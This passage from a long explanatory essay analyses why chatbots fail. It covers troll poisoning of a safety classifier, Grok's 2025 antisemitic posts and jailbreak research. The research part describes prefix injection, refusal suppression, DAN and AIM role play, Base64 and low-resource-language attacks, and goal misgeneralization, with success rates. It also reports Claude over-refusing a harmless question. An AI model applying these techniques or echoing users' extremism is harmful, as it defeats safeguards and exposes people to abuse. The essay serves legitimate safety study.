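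Their main experiment tested a classifier that labels messages safe or unsafe. The experiment did not measure what a chatbot says, but a developer could use such a classifier to decide which messages a chatbot learns from. The team took messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study and divided them among simulated users, about ten each. The users labelled their messages safe or unsafe, and the classifier learned from 200 of the labelled messages. When every user labelled honestly, its error rate on test messages was 4%, with the safe and unsafe classes given equal weight.

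The team then replaced half of the honest users with trolls. As a defence, they trained several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data and used each copy to check labels it had not been trained on. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the defence discarded all of that user's messages. It also discarded any message from the remaining users whose label differed from the prediction. The last column shows the result when the team removed the bad data themselves, knowing which labels were wrong.

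| What the trolls did | Error with no defence | Error with the defence | Error with the bad data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Called every message safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Gave random labels to 80% of messages | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, and called them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The last kind of troll is the most relevant to Tay. Users of a chatbot normally don't label their messages, so a system that learns from everything they write treats all of it as acceptable. Against these trolls, the defence made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened because it had no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages for comparison.

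They had more success with 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, using a classifier already trained on other data. Combining a message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring each one alone. Having an outside standard of what counts as unsafe seems to matter a lot. Microsoft could have applied one to Tay, whose attackers were organized and persistent. But a user who sent a single dictated slogan would have left little history to judge.

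### Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025

A chatbot can reproduce the abuse around it without learning anything, as a later incident shows. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. In an apology posted on X on 12 July, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update affected code that runs before the language model, and xAI said the fault was independent of the model.

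According to xAI, the update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok followed the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI removed the old code. Musk had said a few days earlier that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts.

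If xAI's account is right, Grok's weights stayed the same and users' posts affected it only as part of its input. A chatbot can therefore post abuse that nobody dictated without poisoned training data, which weakens the usual inference about Tay. The comparison is limited because Grok is a far more capable model and nobody outside Microsoft knows how Tay used users' messages. xAI also had a reason to prefer an explanation in which its model was not at fault and the problem could be fixed by deleting a few lines.

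Grok's failure was closer to a jailbreak than Tay's, since the surrounding posts led a modern chat model to produce harmful text of its own. But in a typical jailbreak the user has to overcome the developer's restrictions, whereas xAI's instructions had already pushed Grok towards offensive replies.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen it

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue that Microsoft should have expected Tay to fail. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to interactions. Developers cannot be sure how such software will behave after release, so in their view it always has this kind of vulnerability. They had written in 2008 that a designer's ignorance of what a system might do is itself an ethical lapse, and in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They concede that Microsoft may not have anticipated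 this particular attack, but say it should have anticipated that Tay would do something unexpected.

They recommend, among other things, more testing before release, a controlled environment for early learning, and outside review like the kind universities require for research on people. They also call human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard. They believe it would have kept all of the offensive posts from the public, but that would have required someone to check each post before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 times a minute, so at five seconds a post, checking would have kept eight or nine people busy without a break. That would have been expensive for a chatbot, but Microsoft could have afforded it.

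Lee had taken a different position in the apology, more than a year before their paper. He promised to limit technical exploits but wrote that Microsoft "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses" without learning from mistakes. He argued that developers had to improve such systems with many people, often in public. Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had run for a huge audience without a comparable scandal, gives him some support. It also shows the weakness of relying on experience, because users in one country may not behave like users in another. Ju and colleagues cite Tay and XiaoIce when they warn that trolls differ from place to place.

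Both sides are partly right, since nobody can list every misuse in advance, but asking a chatbot to repeat something offensive is among the first things a hostile tester would try. Lee wrote that the team had stress-tested Tay specifically to make talking to it a positive experience, which suggests that hostile testing was not the main aim.

Miller and colleagues' argument about learning software also depends on what went wrong. They identified the danger correctly if users poisoned Tay's training data. But if most of the abuse came from the repeat command, a chatbot that learned nothing after release would have failed in the same way.

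## When helpfulness and safety training pull against each other

Tay's obedience clashed with filters that Microsoft had deliberately added, so as far as outsiders know, the conflict did not come from training. In a modern chat model, training can cause such a conflict because the same weights have to predict text, follow instructions and refuse some requests. A prompt can then force the model to choose between an answer that safety training taught it to avoid and a response that its text-prediction and instruction training heavily penalize. Wei and colleagues call this failure competing objectives.

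### How a prompt forces the choice

In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a particular agreeable phrase. The model does so because writing the phrase is harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow cheerful agreement in the model's training text, so after writing the phrase, the model is unlikely to refuse and goes on to answer.

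Refusal suppression depends more on instruction following. The attacker sets rules for the reply that exclude apologies, disclaimers and other typical refusal wording. A model that follows these rules is less likely to begin with a usual refusal phrase and more likely to begin an answer. Once it has started to answer, its training in text prediction makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Style rules can have the same effect indirectly. A ban on long words, for example, makes it hard for a model to produce the professionally worded refusals it learned in training.

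Users had found similar methods by trial and error. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a widely shared jailbreak that gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character and a label to put before the character's answers. Another has the model lecture on content policy, write a sentence dismissing the lecture, and then answer.

### Tests on three chat models

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They took half of their 32 curated prompts from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and adapted the other half from Anthropic's records of people trying to draw harmful text out of its models. Both companies had used such examples to guide safety training, which should have made it difficult to jailbreak the models on these prompts.

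The team used a second set to test whether the attacks worked on prompts it had not seen while designing them. GPT-4 generated 500 harmful prompts, and the team removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack. This left 317, which the team did not look at until it had collected the results.

The team compared 30 methods, including prefix injection, refusal suppression, style rules, distracting extra requests, several ways of disguising the text, requests for a Wikipedia article, and combinations of these. Four others were popular jailbreaks from a sharing site, and two used a language model to disguise the request. The 30 also included the unchanged request and altered versions of some attacks as controls. The researchers labelled every response by hand.

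The controls test the competing-objectives explanation most directly. If the agreeable wording of an opening matters, replacing the opening with a neutral greeting should make the attack less effective. If refusal suppression works by ruling out refusals, rules that instead encourage apologies and disclaimers should remove its effect.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
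| Prescribed agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Prescribed neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |

With 32 prompts, 22% against 6% means seven successes to two, and neither opening worked on Claude. The evidence for refusal suppression is stronger, with eight successes to none on GPT-4 and five to none on Claude. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they show only that the wording matters in the way it predicts, not what happened inside the models.

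Combinations worked far better than single methods. The strongest one used prefix injection, refusal suppression, style and formatting rules, an encoded request and the imitation of a website. It succeeded on 94% of the curated prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On the held-out set, at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These totals don't isolate the effect of competing objectives, because two of the three methods also encoded the request, which exploits mismatched generalization.

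The third method, a role-play jailbreak called AIM from the sharing site, succeeded on 86% of the held-out prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Under the role-play attacks, Claude also refused a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". The training had blocked one kind of attack, but it made Claude somewhat less helpful and left it open to other kinds.

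### The conflict in the training objective

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective, pointing to InstructGPT's KL penalty and text-prediction term. Safety training of this kind weighs refusing against staying close to the model's earlier behaviour. Their argument is qualitative, but a result set out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) can be used to quantify the part about the KL penalty.

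For a prompt x, training looks for the model π with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

over its own responses y. As before, r is the reward, π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

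Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β log [ π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ]

Training can't change the first term, because Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward. The average of the logarithm in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line.

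To apply this to jailbreaks, suppose that every refusal of a prompt earns one reward and every compliant answer earns another, lower by Δr. Dividing the probability of refusing by the probability of complying cancels Z(x) and leaves

odds of refusing after training = reference model's odds of refusing × exp(Δr/β)

Training multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If Δr/β is 5, the factor is about 148, and the result depends on how strongly the reference model was inclined to comply:

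| Reference model's odds of complying | Chance of refusing after training |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 94% |
| 100 to 1 | 60% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 13% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1.5% |

Telling the model how to begin its answer could move a request from the top of this table to the bottom without making the answer less harmful or reducing the reward for refusing. To keep the chance of refusing at 94% in the last row, Δr/β would have to rise from 5 to about 12. In InstructGPT, the reference model had already been trained on demonstrations, so its odds reflect instruction following as well as text prediction. An attacker can use either tendency to shift those odds.

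Developers could increase the factor by lowering β, but the penalty also protects the model's other abilities. With β at zero, the objective doesn't refer to the base model. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this leaves room for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce only the few responses with the highest reward.

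The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the calculation holds the reward margin Δr fixed. A real attack may also change Δr, because a reward model can misjudge an unfamiliar prompt. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) proposes this as the main explanation for jailbreaks. In one test, the reward implied by a model's training ranked responses wrongly for about 20% of harmful prompts without a suffix, about 40% with a random suffix, and nearly 99% with a suffix that set off a hidden backdoor. The researchers had planted the backdoor, so the last figure illustrates such a failure more than it indicates how often it causes ordinary jailbreaks.

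The formula also describes training that has reached its optimum, which real training may not do. Things other than an explicit penalty can also keep a model near its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding a penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. Removing the KL term would therefore not necessarily remove the conflict.

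Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a broader conclusion. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and the wording of the request, and let the attacker change only the wording. They prove that jailbreaks remain possible after safety training, assuming the model can still produce harmful answers. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which has some experimental support. Other researchers have extracted harmful answers to direct requests just by changing how software picks tokens. Su and colleagues also blame the KL penalty for tying the model to a reference model that can still produce such answers. They report that changing the training objective made models more resistant to jailbreaks on two collections of harmful requests without lowering their scores on a test of general ability.

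### Conflicts in older systems

GPT-2 had only one training objective, but its trigger shows how far a prompt can shift a base model's odds. When the prompt was only the name of a racial group, 2% of continuations were explicitly racist. The trigger raised that to 63%, which multiplied the odds by about 83. A shift that large towards complying would cancel most of the factor of 148 in the illustration, though Wallace's team needed a gradient search to find the trigger.

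Image classifiers did have two conflicting goals, being accurate and being hard to fool. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple task in which no classifier can achieve both. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is almost pure noise, but its average leans very slightly towards the label.

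Suppose there are 10,000 of these noisy features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One alone is nearly useless for predicting the label. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every noisy feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the mean now averages −0.03 times the label, and a classifier that uses it is wrong more than 99% of the time. The feature that matches the label 95% of the time has a value of +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

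A classifier that uses only this reliable feature scores 95% with or without the attack. To do better on ordinary examples, it has to use the noisy ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if p is the reliability of the good feature and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this is 19 times δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples can score at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% accuracy can score at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the conflict is in the task itself.

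The researchers similarly found that, on real images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method called TRADES. Its loss separates a classifier's ordinary errors from the extra ones an attacker can cause, and balances the two. This resembles the balance between reward and the KL penalty in training a chat model.

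A jailbreak through competing objectives uses one thing the model learned, such as following instructions, to defeat its safety training. Attacks on images work even on classifiers trained only for accuracy, so they do not need such a conflict. The older research showed that making a system safer can reduce its performance, but it did not show that an attacker could use a system's good performance against its safety.

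The mathematics of the conflict predates chat models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces the KL-penalized objective to control theory from 2005 and 2007, and its use in language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. According to *Agentic Monte Carlo*, the formula for the optimum was known in control theory by 2018. Someone could have worked out then that a prompt able to shift the reference model's odds far enough would defeat a refusal trained this way. But to test whether an ordinary written prompt could do it, they would have needed a model that followed instructions and refused some of them.

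### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific explanation of why prescribed openings work. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest close to what the base model would produce. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

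The team tested the effect of such an opening on the base version of the same model, which had no safety training. The model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For Gemma-7B, another base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can produce good results in ordinary tests just by making the opening more likely.

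Researchers compared the probabilities that a chat model and its base model assigned to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat finish it, the model gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues blame gaps in the training data. People who write demonstrations do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards only for responses it produces itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from. Under the formula above, training that reached the optimum would still multiply the odds of turning back after a harmful opening, provided that turning back earned a higher reward. In practice, the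 model gets little or no training in that situation.

To fill the gap, the team used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples drawn from these requests, they gave the model up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from that point. They also included harmless requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
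|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Wei's team had suggested that developers might have to include human values from the start of text-prediction training to remove competing objectives completely. The results in the table suggest that a much smaller change can remove much of the weakness, though suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time.

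This account partly refines the competing-objectives explanation, since both rely on a base model's tendency to continue what it has begun. It explains prefix injection and adversarial suffixes well, because both are designed to make the model begin with an agreeable opening. It explains less about why the model follows the instruction to write that opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so the remaining error and the gradient are small. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, token probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5, which supports a weaker version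 of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow training to weaker learning signals at later tokens.

Lyu and colleagues disagree that deeper refusals would be enough. They inserted a short piece of a harmful answer into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could switch to answering, even after a long stretch of refusing. Users of ordinary chat websites can't edit the model's reply this way, but the result shows that the weakness extends beyond the opening of the reply. They propose training the model to recover from the most damaging insertion at any point, an approach based on adversarial training for image classifiers.

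Another remedy is to postpone the decision to answer or refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation first. The effect of the training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so changing the first few tokens no longer determines the outcome.

### How far training can settle the conflict

Researchers have also refined the idea of competing objectives. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say the conflict arises when a response is both helpful and harmful, such as an answer to a dangerous question presented as an educational one. Their version leaves out the model's training to predict text, which is central to Wei's explanation of prefix injection. They also add a third cause of jailbreaks, lack of robustness, which occurs when safety training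 included a type of request but had too few examples of it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) stays closer to the original idea and lists prefix injection and refusal suppression among attacks that give a model conflicting goals.

In training data, the more helpful of two responses can also be the more harmful. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asked for a politician's home address, supplying it scored 10.09 points higher than refusing for helpfulness and 45.38 points lower for harmlessness. Other conflicts are easier to resolve. A response that refused to help with a phishing website but offered legitimate guidance scored 16.87 points higher than a bare refusal for helpfulness and only 6.19 points lower for harmlessness.

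A single reward has to merge judgments of helpfulness and harm into one number. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, collects these judgments separately and maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this method does not formally guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit.

Models do not always learn to be both safe and helpful, even when that is possible. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of training models that use tools to carry out tasks. Gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once followed the same trade-off. Yet the training data included models that scored highly on both, often by gathering information and offering the user a choice before acting.

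How much helpfulness a model loses also depends on the training method. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), training on preferences between responses often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an attack, but the preference training made the model less helpful. One form of consistency training sometimes made a model slightly more helpful while blocking a few more jailbreaks, so safety training does not always reduce helpfulness.

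Developers can also train a model to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses training examples in which a lower-priority message asks for something that competes with a higher-priority task. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B kept to the higher-priority task 34.3 percentage points more often, and Gemma4-12B-it did so 19.4 points more often. But in the kind of jailbreak Wei's team studied, the harmful request and the instructions that help it succeed arrive in the same message from the same user, so ranking messages by priority is not enough to determine which part the model should follow.

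## When abilities reach further than safety training

Some jailbreaks work without giving the model any instruction that conflicts with refusing. A user can translate a harmful request into Zulu, add nothing else, and get an answer that the model would have refused to give in English. Wei and colleagues attribute such cases to mismatched generalization. A base model learns from text in many languages, file formats and codes, but developers use far fewer and less varied examples for safety training. The model can therefore understand some requests that are unlike anything it learned to refuse, and may answer them as if they were harmless.

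In the odds formula, training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the extra reward for refusing. A prescribed opening shifts the reference model's odds and can leave Δr unchanged. An unfamiliar kind of input can do the reverse. Suppose the reference model's odds of complying stay at 10 to 1 while Δr shrinks:

| Δr/β | Factor | Chance of refusing after training |
|---|---|---|
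| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 0 | 1 | 9% |

In the last row, safety training has had no effect. Strictly, the formula applies only to prompts that training includes. If training leaves out a kind of input, the reward model never scores the model's replies to it, and any tendency to refuse has to carry over from other inputs. For such inputs, Δr stands for how much of that tendency carries over.

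### Requests written in Base64

Base64 is a standard way to encode files as plain text. It turns an English sentence into a string of letters and digits that few people can read. Wei and colleagues think that large models learn Base64 during pretraining and that safety training probably contains nothing like it. They encoded their 32 curated prompts in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64, then tried encoding only the request or only the reply.

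| Part in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | 0% |
| Request only | 9% | 0% |
| Reply only | 6% | 3% |
| Request and reply | 34% | 38% |

The team concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. This conclusion rests on a one-prompt difference on GPT-4, and Claude's results differ by one prompt in the opposite direction. Encoding both had a much clearer effect, with 11 successes on GPT-4 and 12 on Claude.

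These results don't fit the simplest version of the explanation, that the models fail to recognize encoded requests as harmful. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the requests and Claude refused 97%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the part of a reply already written affects whether the model refuses, as it does in prefix injection. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply is consistent with this. A model that has learned to open refusals with certain English phrases may not have been trained to open them in Base64.

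The mismatch can therefore affect the output as well as the input, and Peláez-González and colleagues include this distinction in their classification. Their output examples include supplying the start of a reply and changing how software picks tokens. They expect the problem to grow as developers add abilities such as vision, because developers can collect images for the first stage of training from the web, while people have to produce safety examples by hand.

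The attack also depends on whether the model can read the code. With ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4's responses were unclear for 62% of prompts and Claude's for 91%. The attack succeeded on only 16% of prompts with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same difficulty with Base64. A model that learns to read ROT13 without learning to refuse requests written in it would become easier to attack.

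Models can also help find these gaps. When Wei's team asked models to disguise requests in a form they could still understand, Claude used Base64, and GPT-4 used Spanish with digits in place of similar-looking letters.

### Requests in languages with little training text

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated its replies back into English. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training.

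| Language of the request | On-topic answers | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 66% |

An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages succeeded in at least one of them for 79% of the requests, while four tries in languages with plenty of text, including Italian and Mandarin, succeeded for only 11%. GPT-4's weak command of Hmong and Guarani explains the low success rates in those languages more than refusals do, since it refused fewer requests in them than in Scots Gaelic. Even when the attack succeeded, the answers were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak. In one case, GPT-4 misinterpreted a request for a hacking "script" as a request for the script of a play.

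Yong and colleagues classify the attack as mismatched generalization, though they could not examine GPT-4's training to confirm it. They also tried Base64, which by then succeeded on only one of the 520 requests. The two studies used different requests and versions of GPT-4, so the fall from 34% is not an exact measure of improvement. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64 attacks in particular, but any such protection did not extend to Zulu.

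Open models allow a closer test of whether models fail to recognize harmful requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

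The team then took the method Arditi's group had used to study refusal and applied it to the ten best-represented languages. They used the resulting direction inside the models to score how harmful each request was. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model usually failed to refuse.

But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower harmfulness scores on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers raised the scores artificially, refusals often returned, though the low-resource languages needed a larger increase. The harmfulness score is not the reward margin in the formula, but the pattern resembles a margin that has shrunk without disappearing. These models often detected the harm, but too weakly to refuse, so it is too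 strong to say that they understood the request without recognizing it as harmful.

### Tests on newer models

Translation alone may no longer work as well. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested 47 harmful prompts in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. Conversations that approached the harmful subject over several messages worked much better, but they also worked in English, at rates between 52.7% and 83.6%.

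The pair conclude that poor translation holds back attacks in low-resource languages. When native speakers corrected the machine translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the success rate rose from 49% to 62% in isiZulu and from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa. It also rose from 73% to 88% in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the gain may have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

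Other tests still find large gaps between languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. That test used only 14 prompts, and a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer, so the result may be compatible with Marx and Dunaiski's. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), only about half of the responses to jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models tested. Japanese is well represented on the web, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

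An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar elements in a new way. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harmful request, while the full combination succeeded in five. The team, from a security company, takes this as evidence that safety training had covered the techniques separately but not in combination.

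That evidence is thin. The test used 70 prompts on one model, and one extra category would change the rate by 14 percentage points. The breakdown reports only one of the techniques separately, so it doesn't show that the model resisted each of them. A combined prompt also gives the model more instructions, so the prompt could work through competing objectives.

### Filters that could not read the message

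Spammers got misspelled words past filters long before chat models existed. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) fooled Perspective in much the same way. Gehman's team later used that detector on GPT-2's output.

They took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website and made small changes to the offensive words, such as repeating a letter or adding a dot in the middle. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on the same word in others, so an attacker could build a reusable dictionary. Perspective scored most misspelled or random words at 34%, which suggests that it treated them all as unknown. Adding "not" to the phrases reversed the insults, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement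 since that study.

Misspelling attacks on Perspective and spam filters resemble the Base64 jailbreak, but they exploit a different failure. A person reading a misspelled insult still understood it, but Perspective did not. The misspellings made both Perspective and the spam filters worse at classifying text, which was their only task. In the Base64 attack, the same model decodes the request, understands it and writes the answer.

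Email spam is a good precedent for attacks on filters around a chat model, but a poor one for failures of trained refusal. When a separate filter sits in front of the model, the model takes the place of the person reading the email, and an attacker can succeed with any text that the model can read and the filter can't. Tay's prepared answers had a similar weakness, since they covered only certain subjects while users could raise any.

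### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

A closer parallel comes from small networks that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The team trained each agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places.

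The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had apparently learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the team made the wall passable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the collection rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication of the experiment, an agent that ignored the coin would still have collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent collected it only 3.63 percentage points more often, perhaps because it had learned to avoid getting killed or stuck.

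Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They say it requires training varied enough to produce skills that work in new settings, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

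Safety training can leave the same ambiguity. If every harmful request in the training data is in ordinary English, a model that refuses all harmful requests earns the same reward as one that refuses only those in ordinary English. Both rules fit the training data equally well, just as going to the coin and going to the end of the level did in the original CoinRun levels. The two models behave differently only when someone writes a harmful request in another form, such as Base64 or Zulu.

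The CoinRun agent is only a partial match for a jailbroken chat model. In both cases, competence carries over to new inputs but its intended use does not. However, the agent learned its skills and its goal together, from one reward, whereas a chat model learns most of its abilities and its refusals in separate stages, which leaves the gap that Wei and colleagues describe. The agent also had no forbidden behaviour to hold back, and nobody designed the new levels to extract something from it. The filter cases resemble jailbreaks only in that the input was disguised.

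### Whether every failure on unfamiliar inputs would count

Machine learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. If all such failures counted as mismatched generalization, the term would explain very little, and almost any mistake by an old classifier would be a precursor of jailbreaks.

In mismatched generalization, a model keeps its ability when the input changes but loses its restraint. GPT-4's confused replies to requests in Hmong don't qualify, since the ability failed as well. Wei's scoring rule reflects this by counting a jailbreak as successful only when the model gives an on-topic answer. Perspective's errors don't qualify either. The CoinRun agent's behavior does if "restraint" is broadened to mean the goal that directs the agent's abilities.

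Langosco's team turned the distinction into a formal definition. For a path τ that an agent takes through its environment, they compare two probabilities. One, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path averaged over agents pursuing different possible goals. The other, p_dev(τ), is the average over "devices", which choose each action by a fixed rule from what they observe. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

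p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The calculation was tested on paths constructed to represent each kind of failure in a simple grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so it can't be applied directly to a chat model.

A harder problem is circular reasoning. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so when an attack works, researchers tend to infer that training did not cover that input. By that reasoning, no successful attack could count against the theory. The language tests partly avoid this problem. Aziz and colleagues grouped languages by their share of web text, which does not depend on whether the models refused, and refusals fell from group to group as the theory predicts. The CoinRun experiments avoid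 it more fully, because the researchers controlled the training data and could remove the failure by adding the missing cases.

### Safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data alone will not close the gap. Each new ability gives attackers another way to write a request, and they can combine abilities, so the number of forms that safety training must cover grows much faster than the number of abilities. They propose "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

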